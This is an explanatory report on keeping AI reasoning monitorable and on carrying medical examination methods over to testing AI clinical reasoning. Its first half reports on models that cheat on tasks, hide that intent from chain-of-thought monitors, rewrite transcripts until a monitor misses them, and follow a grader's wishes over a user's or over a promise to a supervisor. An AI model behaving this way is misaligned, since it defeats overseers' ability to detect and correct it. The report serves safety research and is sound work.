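OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for expressing an intention to cheat reduced cheating somewhat, but almost none of the remaining cheating was detectable from its reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers put no strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Its monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and the company expects this advantage to grow as models' work becomes too long for people to review.

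In OpenAI's experiments, putting light pressure on models' written reasoning during training made the models more capable. The company still advises extreme caution, because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. Ungraded reasoning may contain text unfit for customers, so OpenAI suggests showing them a summary written by a separate model.

The U.S. Army has a similar reason for not grading after-action reviews. However, a sergeant has to decide to keep quiet, while training can lead a model to leave things out of its written reasoning without any such decision.

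A test in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how well a monitor works when a model repeatedly tries to evade it. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every type of cheating often enough for staff to treat it as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, with the monitor's comments available between rounds, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor, but a developer who did would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

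Models may not follow their own reasoning if it isn't graded. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiments, models rewarded only for their answers often played moves that contradicted their own analysis, and step rewards largely prevented this.

### Anthropic's accidental exposures

A developer can also reward the chain of thought by mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued to avoid training on this reasoning. In its April update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which could have scored the reasoning along with the answer. The error also affected Claude Opus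 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much this exposure changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to keep a secret. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. It was also much more capable than those models, so the exposure may not be the cause of the increase.

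Anthropic revised its estimates in August 2026, in a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The new figures were 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more such leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to Mowshowitz, the company now thinks the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it sees no sign that the reasoning became less faithful.

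*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that simple checks would have caught the larger error. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.27%, the chance is only 24%, and a developer would need about 1,100 examples to raise it to 95%. An automatic check would work better for rare leaks. The developer changes only the chain of thought and sees whether the reward changes.

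Even a developer with no leaks may shape the reasoning indirectly. One contributor to Redwood Research's article suspects that Claude models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so that rewards for answers also affect how they write their reasoning. Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

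### When a faulty reward applies only to the answer

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that reasoning can become uninformative even when the reward never depends on it. Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of each of three models on three tasks, one with a reward that matched the request and the other with a reward that favoured something different. The table shows how often the models did what the faulty reward favoured.

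| Request | Faulty reward favoured | With the proper reward | With the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the Gemini model's answer to the Claude model's | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor then read the request and the chain of thought, but not the answer. It flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model had followed the faulty reward. In the first task, models reasoned mainly about keeping to the length limit, then wrote up to three times that length. Yan and Hewitt argue that this happens because the models reason about what the prompt asks for, while training changes their answers to suit the reward.

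These rewards contradicted the request every time, whereas a developer's mistakes usually affect only some tasks. Anyone who counted the words would also have noticed the problem at once. The result is most worrying for work whose faults are hard to see in the finished product.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what its reward seems to favour. They collect answers that earned different rewards during training and have a language model guess what the reward measures. They then add the guess that most improves an untrained model's reward to the training prompts. This raised monitorability by an average of 42 percentage points on one measure and 24 on another. One programming model began to write that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The method makes a fault in the reward much easier for a developer to find, but doesn't correct it.

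### Training models to disclose what influenced them

A more direct approach is to train models to mention hints and other influences. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that were identical except that one also included relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly or an incentive to misstate a fact.

In the simplest of the three methods, one copy of a model receives private instructions to explain how it used or rejected the added information, and a second copy learns to write similar explanations without those instructions. In another, the instructed copy guides the second copy's own attempts. The third uses reinforcement learning, with AI judges scoring the reasoning and the answer. All three generally improved monitorability on 12 tasks from a separate benchmark, though by varying amounts.

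Measuring that improvement is difficult, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it gives that answer to 50 of 100 questions with the hint and 20 without it. The hint then caused at least 30 of the 50. If a monitor flags 24 of the 50, all 24 could be among the 30 that the hint caused, a detection rate of 80%. Or 20 of the flags could fall on the other answers, leaving only four correct detections, or 13%. Fu and colleagues prove that the true rate lies between two limits:

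lower limit = (d + R − 1) ÷ R

upper limit = d ÷ R

Here d is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags (0.48 in the example). R is the smallest share that the hint must have caused (0.6). A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

Guan and colleagues' monitorability score for such tests uses the upper limit, so it can overstate how well training worked. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disclose suggested answers to logic problems. The score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points, but the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22, so a developer should not count the result as an improvement.

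Models might also learn to mention every hint, whether or not it mattered. Fu and colleagues guard against this by including examples in which the model explains that it rejected the hint, and by penalising false alarms in their scoring.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward informative reasoning without specifying what it should disclose. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for the same question. A program then calculates how probable each answer is after its own chain of thought and after each of the others:

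reward = ln(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability over all the reasoning) ÷ answer length

Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer from one of them has a probability of 0.8 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally probable after all four, the reward is zero, so reasoning that has no bearing on the answer gets no reward, even if it looks thorough.

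A model could earn this reward by developing a private code, in which an innocent phrase reliably leads to a particular answer. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model when a given chain of thought starts leading to different answers. They also concentrate training on the least informative reasoning. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one, but they acknowledge that this can't guarantee honest reasoning.

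They tested the method on a small programming model that they had deliberately trained to cheat and evade a monitor.

| Version of the model | Cheating flagged | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method also produced the highest share of programs that passed hidden tests, 48.6%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised the share of cheating that the monitor flagged to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

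In another test, the researchers trained a much larger model to write shorter reasoning, which made the reasoning less complete and harder to follow. Their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on hard science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. It recovered 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics. These gains are worthwhile, but smaller than the "most or all" that the researchers report in their abstract. An AI judge assigned the scores, and it may have missed gaps that a person would notice.

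### Models that try to please the grader

Training for disclosure assumes that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it thinks the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much behaviour depends on such beliefs. In one earlier example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

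The researchers didn't rely on such reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without writing about it. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and the developer preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the first style:

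grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style and the developer opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. It matters that the preferences are opposed, because otherwise a model that learned only that graders like a style might use it assuming that users like it too.

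Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The grader gap rose over these stages, whether the opposing preference came from the user, the developer or a fictional European regulation. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, much more than the early version's did.

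This run had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. The measure worked well when the researchers tested it on models with known tendencies. For example, the grader gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

### People who know their audience's views

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar tendency in people. In *Accountability and complexity of thought* (1983), he asked participants for their thoughts on controversial issues such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they didn't know. Others expected to remain anonymous. Participants who knew their audience's views shifted their stated positions in that direction. Those who expected to face someone with unknown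 views gave more complex accounts and paid more attention to opposing arguments.

An examiner who doesn't reveal a preferred diagnosis may therefore get more careful reasoning from a candidate. Withholding a preference is less effective in AI training, where a model can learn a grader's preferences from thousands of rewards without anyone stating them.

### Why grader-pleasing can spread

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward if the trait tends to accompany high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

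change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with w ÷ average of w

In biology, w is an individual's number of offspring, but in training it can stand for the factor by which an update changes the probability of an answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers, four right and four wrong, and thinks about the grader in three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. If training makes each right answer 10% more probable and each wrong one 10% less, the share of answers that involve thinking about the grader rises from 50% to 52.5%. Such changes can add up over many updates. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in real training runs.

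Varied training may especially favour grader-pleasing. Working out what the grader wants can earn marks on any task, whereas answering "heart failure" every time earns them only in a question bank full of heart failure. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. Developers add variety partly to get rid of narrow tricks, but doing so may encourage the more general trick of pleasing the grader.

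### Acting on what the reasoning reveals

A developer who finds a plan to cheat in a chain of thought can correct the task instead of penalising the plan. In OpenAI's 2025 training run, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every programming task. Staff fixed the faults that allowed them, and the rate of cheating then fell sharply. When Anthropic later added monitoring to its higher-risk training tasks, it designed the monitor so that the model would gain nothing by evading it, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

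Repeated corrections can still teach a model to pass the monitor if staff keep adjusting the training until the warnings stop. Anthropic tries to prevent this by using its monitors and audits only to find problems. When they find one, staff write a simple new test for it, use that test to develop a fix, and take the data for the fix from a source separate from both. If the monitors then detect less cheating, the model is less likely to have merely learned to pass them.

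## Carrying professional examinations over to AI models

Medical educators have spent decades finding out what their reasoning tests measure in people. AI researchers have given several of these tests to models, and some models now outscore doctors. A high score is hard to interpret because the same test can measure different things in doctors and models. Each score below applies only to the model tested, and most of those models are more than a year old.

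### Script concordance tests

In 2025, the neurology resident Liam McCoy and colleagues gave models 750 script concordance questions, which ask how a new piece of information affects a diagnosis or plan. According to their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the questions came from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models are unlikely to have memorised most of the answers. For comparison, the researchers had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. The table gives five of the ten models' scores in the final version, as listed in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*

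| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 | 52.1% |

Models matched or outperformed students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Models also chose the ends of the scale too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained a red herring, which models treated as significant about 90% of the time.

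Some of the gap between models and doctors may come from the scoring, which often gives little credit for an extreme answer even when its direction is right. The red herrings are a more serious problem, because any answer to them except 0 is wrong. Reducing the scale to three answers (less likely, no change, more likely) and rescoring everyone would separate the two problems.

The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some improvements meant to help models reason made their overconfidence worse. The scores only partly fit this claim. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored lower than GPT-4o, which doesn't, but o3 also reasons at length and scored highest.

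### Scores for written reasoning

Stephanie Cabral and colleagues tested GPT-4, released in 2023, on the R-IDEA scale, which gives up to ten points for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. Each of 21 attending physicians and 18 residents worked through one of 20 cases in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, listing and justifying possible diagnoses at each stage. GPT-4 did all 20 cases (Mitchell, 2024, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*). The error rates in the table come from MDedge.

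| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 scored highest although it reasoned incorrectly about five times as often as the residents. The attending physicians also outscored the residents despite making nearly as many errors as GPT-4, so the scale seems to miss some unsound reasoning in people too. An answer can summarise the case, rank the diagnoses and justify each one, and still be wrong. The residents' error rate is imprecise because it reflects only about two incorrect responses.

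Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview. It got a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. When nearly every answer gets a perfect score, the scale can't distinguish one good model from another. o1-preview did not list a significantly larger share of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses at the first stage than GPT-4 or the doctors did. The comparison scores came from the earlier study, according to the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, so nobody marked the doctors and the new model side by side.

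On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this kind of scoring rewards long lists. In another part of the study, which scored plans for diagnostic tests, one plan was still rated at least "helpful" despite including an excessive bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations. If the objection is right, the researchers repeated the mistake of the patient management problems, in which candidates could score well by ordering everything.

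The study's comparison on emergency patients is more convincing. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, released in December 2024, and two attending physicians the records of 76 real patients at three points in their care. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

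| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

A longer list of diagnoses could also raise the score here, because any list that contains the right diagnosis gets full marks. But when the graders had to guess whether a list came from a model or a person, one said "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They could probably have told the difference if the model's lists had been much longer. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and they worked only from text, without seeing the patients.

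### Poor results at the start of a case

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, presenting each case one stage at a time. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from the second half of 2025. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses early in the case.

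The second figure depends heavily on how answers were marked. A model passed a question only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. In an analysis of the proportion correct, which evidently gave partial credit, models scored only eight percentage points lower on questions about possible diagnoses than on questions about which tests to order.

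Rao and colleagues also left the models' reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. They conclude that models settle on an answer too early whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty, but no clinicians took the test. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, which did include physicians, both the physicians and the model did worse at the early stage, and the model's lead was widest there. Rao and colleagues' results are good evidence that models do worse with less information, but they aren't good evidence that models do worse than doctors.

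### Newer models

Published tests lag behind the models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. It compared the urgency advised in 150 answers from each model with a reference level. The two matched exactly in 77.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 70.7% of Gemini's and 63.3% of Grok's. Among the 50 high-risk answers from each model, the advised urgency was too low in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of Grok's.

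An earlier study of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, mention both this result and a critique that the study's exam-style questions were unlike the way people talk to a chatbot. The cases, formats and products all differ, so the drop from 52% to 8% doesn't measure progress.

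None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. A permanent test that developers can submit new models to would produce results sooner. The ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* works this way, using specialists' rubrics and AI judges, but in May 2026 it still listed its script concordance test as "coming soon".

### Millions of graded attempts

A doctor may sit an oral board once or twice, whereas DeepSeek-AI graded about 5.3 million answers in the training run described at the start of this report. If one answer in a thousand accidentally exploits a flaw in the marking, a run of that size contains thousands of such answers for training to reinforce. A marking scheme that has worked for years with human candidates may therefore fail as a reward. Cases used in training also can no longer be used to examine the model fairly.

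An examination can lose value even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The developer should use one set of cases to choose a version and another to measure the score it reports.

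A model may also have seen the cases in its training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases published before and after the end of its training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, address the problem with a benchmark whose questions researchers can regenerate.

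### Taking the same case again

Models are in some ways easier to examine than people because they can take hundreds of cases in a day, which removes the main obstacle that case specificity creates. Even if scores on any two cases correlate at only 0.13, as in the computer test discussed earlier, 100 cases give a reliability of 0.94. Someone still has to write those cases and decide the right answers.

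Changing one fact at a time also works better on a model than on a human candidate, because the model doesn't remember the first version of the case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this method to test for bias. An examiner should also run the unchanged case several times, because a model that gives the same patient a different level of urgency on each run is unreliable even if its average is right.

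### Colleagues, liability and a career

An examination is only one protection patients have against a bad doctor. Ines will have worked under supervision for years before she takes an oral board. Afterwards, colleagues may notice if she keeps missing strokes, patients can sue her, and the state can take away her license. Her examiners can accept some uncertainty because these other checks exist.

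A model has no license or career to lose. Patients may be able to sue the company behind it, which gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't directly affect the model's decisions. An examiner could tell the model that someone will review its work. But Højmark and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes its grader wants, so good conduct under review is only weak evidence that the model will behave well when no one is checking.

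A model's mistakes also spread further than a doctor's. If Ines overlooks strokes in young people, she endangers the patients she sees. A model that overlooks them will do so in every hospital that uses it, and a doctor who asks another copy for a second opinion will probably get the same mistake. Hospitals therefore need their own ways of catching a model's errors, such as regular audits, and a quick way to switch it off.

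### Examiners who know less than the candidate

Examiners usually know more than the people they examine, but this is doubtful when the examinee is a model that diagnoses emergency patients better than two attending physicians. The graders in that comparison gave the same score only 54% of the time. In *ER-Reason*, two emergency physicians independently rated, on a five-point scale, how new evidence should affect the possible diagnoses in 194 real cases. They gave the same rating 52.6% of the time.

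When a model disagrees with experts, it may be wrong or it may have noticed something they missed. An answer key based on the experts' views counts both as errors. Mehandru and colleagues aim for models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with one another. That is a sensible minimum, but it can't identify a model that is better than the physicians. Their scoring improves on the usual script concordance key because it penalises an answer according to its distance from the physicians' consensus. Answering +2 instead of +1 is penalised a quarter as much as answering +2 instead of −2.

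Examiners can check the experts' judgments against cases that later tests settled, as with a script concordance panel. Graders should also record their own view before reading the model's explanation. McCoy warns that models can "explain a mistake in a way that makes you agree", and a grader who knows less than the model is especially easy to persuade.

### Tests that measure something else in a model

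A busy doctor needs several minutes to write out and justify five possible diagnoses, so a complete note is some evidence of care. A model can write one in seconds for any patient, whether or not the list influenced its decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, researchers asked GPT-4 to reason in several styles that doctors use, and its accuracy stayed about the same. They suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnosis first and then written it up in the requested style.

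In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) combine ideas from key-feature problems, script concordance tests and OSCEs into a rubric that scores seven areas from 1 to 5. They say it assesses a model's "expressed" reasoning, and that a score is not direct evidence of how the model reached its answer. To learn that, they say, an examiner has to change the evidence and observe the effect. The rubric flags dangerous errors separately so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them. Nobody has yet tested its reliability or validity.

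Follow-up questions can also measure the wrong thing. A student who drops a correct diagnosis when the examiner looks sceptical probably didn't understand it well, but a model may drop it because training has taught it to agree with people. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that models gave up right and wrong answers alike when researchers used a naive challenge from an authority. The researchers then supplied counter-evidence and told the models to change their answer only if the evidence warranted it. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Groups of models that agreed on a wrong answer changed it 14.0–26.5% of the time, while groups that agreed on a right answer changed it only 3.3–5.5% of the time.

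A model's multiple-choice score may reflect familiarity with the answers. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a check by Suhana Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in 68 examination questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had only learned to recognise the usual answer would get these questions wrong. People may also find them harder, so a fair version would compare how far doctors' and models' scores fall.

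### Examining a resident and a model on emergency triage

Triage means deciding how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* explains that the index takes into account how ill the patient is and what tests and treatment they are likely to need. Nurses usually assign the level. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Ines, now a resident, and a model could each triage patients safely.

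In one invented case, a 45-year-old woman says she has a migraine. Her pulse, blood pressure and temperature are normal, so triage level 3 is reasonable. When asked, she adds that the pain reached its worst within seconds while she was lifting a box, and that her neck is stiff. She may be bleeding around the brain, so she should now be at level 2. The candidate must give a level and a reason before seeing each new piece of information. This format suits both human and AI candidates, and it tests a known weakness of models. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that they stick to the patient's first complaint in triage.

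The final diagnosis would make a poor answer key. Most people with such a headache turn out not to have a bleed, but level 2 is still right for them when they arrive. The nurse's chosen level is also a poor key, although researchers often use it, as in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). In *ER-Reason*, DeepSeek-R1 matched the level in the patient's record 61.4% of the time, and some of the mismatches may have come from errors in the record. A better key would come from several experienced triage staff who see only what was known at the time and discuss their disagreements.

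The hospital should count levels that are too low separately from those that are too high. Putting a patient too low can be fatal, but a candidate who put everyone at level 2 would never make that mistake and would still leave the sickest patients waiting behind people with sprained ankles.

Measuring rare, dangerous mistakes takes many cases. By the formula used earlier to compare two doctors, distinguishing an 8% rate of under-triage from a 16% rate requires 201 high-risk cases per candidate. The model can work through that many in an afternoon, while Ines might manage 20, so her examiners have to rely more on questioning her and on what her supervisors see.

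| Part of the assessment | For Ines | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test of the triage rules | Keep it | Drop it, because models already do very well on such tests |
| Cases that unfold in stages | Use about 20 | Use several hundred new ones and keep them out of training |
| Separate counts of levels too low and too high | Keep them | Keep them |
| Written reasons | Mark them | Read them to find faults, but give no marks for them |
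| Follow-up questions | Ask them aloud about a few cases | Use neutral wording, after right and wrong answers alike |
| Changing one fact | Give the two versions to different residents | Give both versions to the model, several times each |
| Examining a patient | Use an actor | Drop it, and test the model on incomplete notes |
| Supervised work | Have a senior doctor check her decisions | Run it in the background while nurses decide |
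| Repeat assessment | Hold it at fixed intervals | Hold it after every update |

In the headache case, the changed fact could be how fast the pain came on. If it built up over a day and the neck is not stiff, the level should go back to 3. Changing the patient's native language should not affect the level. Ines would remember the first version, so her examiners can use this test only on residents as a group.

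The actor matters because Ines can see that a patient is pale or confused before anyone writes it down, while a model that works from text depends on what a nurse enters. The hospital should therefore find out whether the model asks about missing information. *ELICITED* (2026) tests this by making models gather facts through conversation.

If nurses will see the model's suggestions, the hospital also has to test the nurses and the model together. In an earlier study that Brodeur and colleagues cite, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on six diagnostic cases, compared with 76% for physicians with access to it and 74% for physicians without it. The hospital could show the model's suggestions on randomly chosen shifts and hide them on the others, then compare how often nurses give high-risk patients too low a priority.
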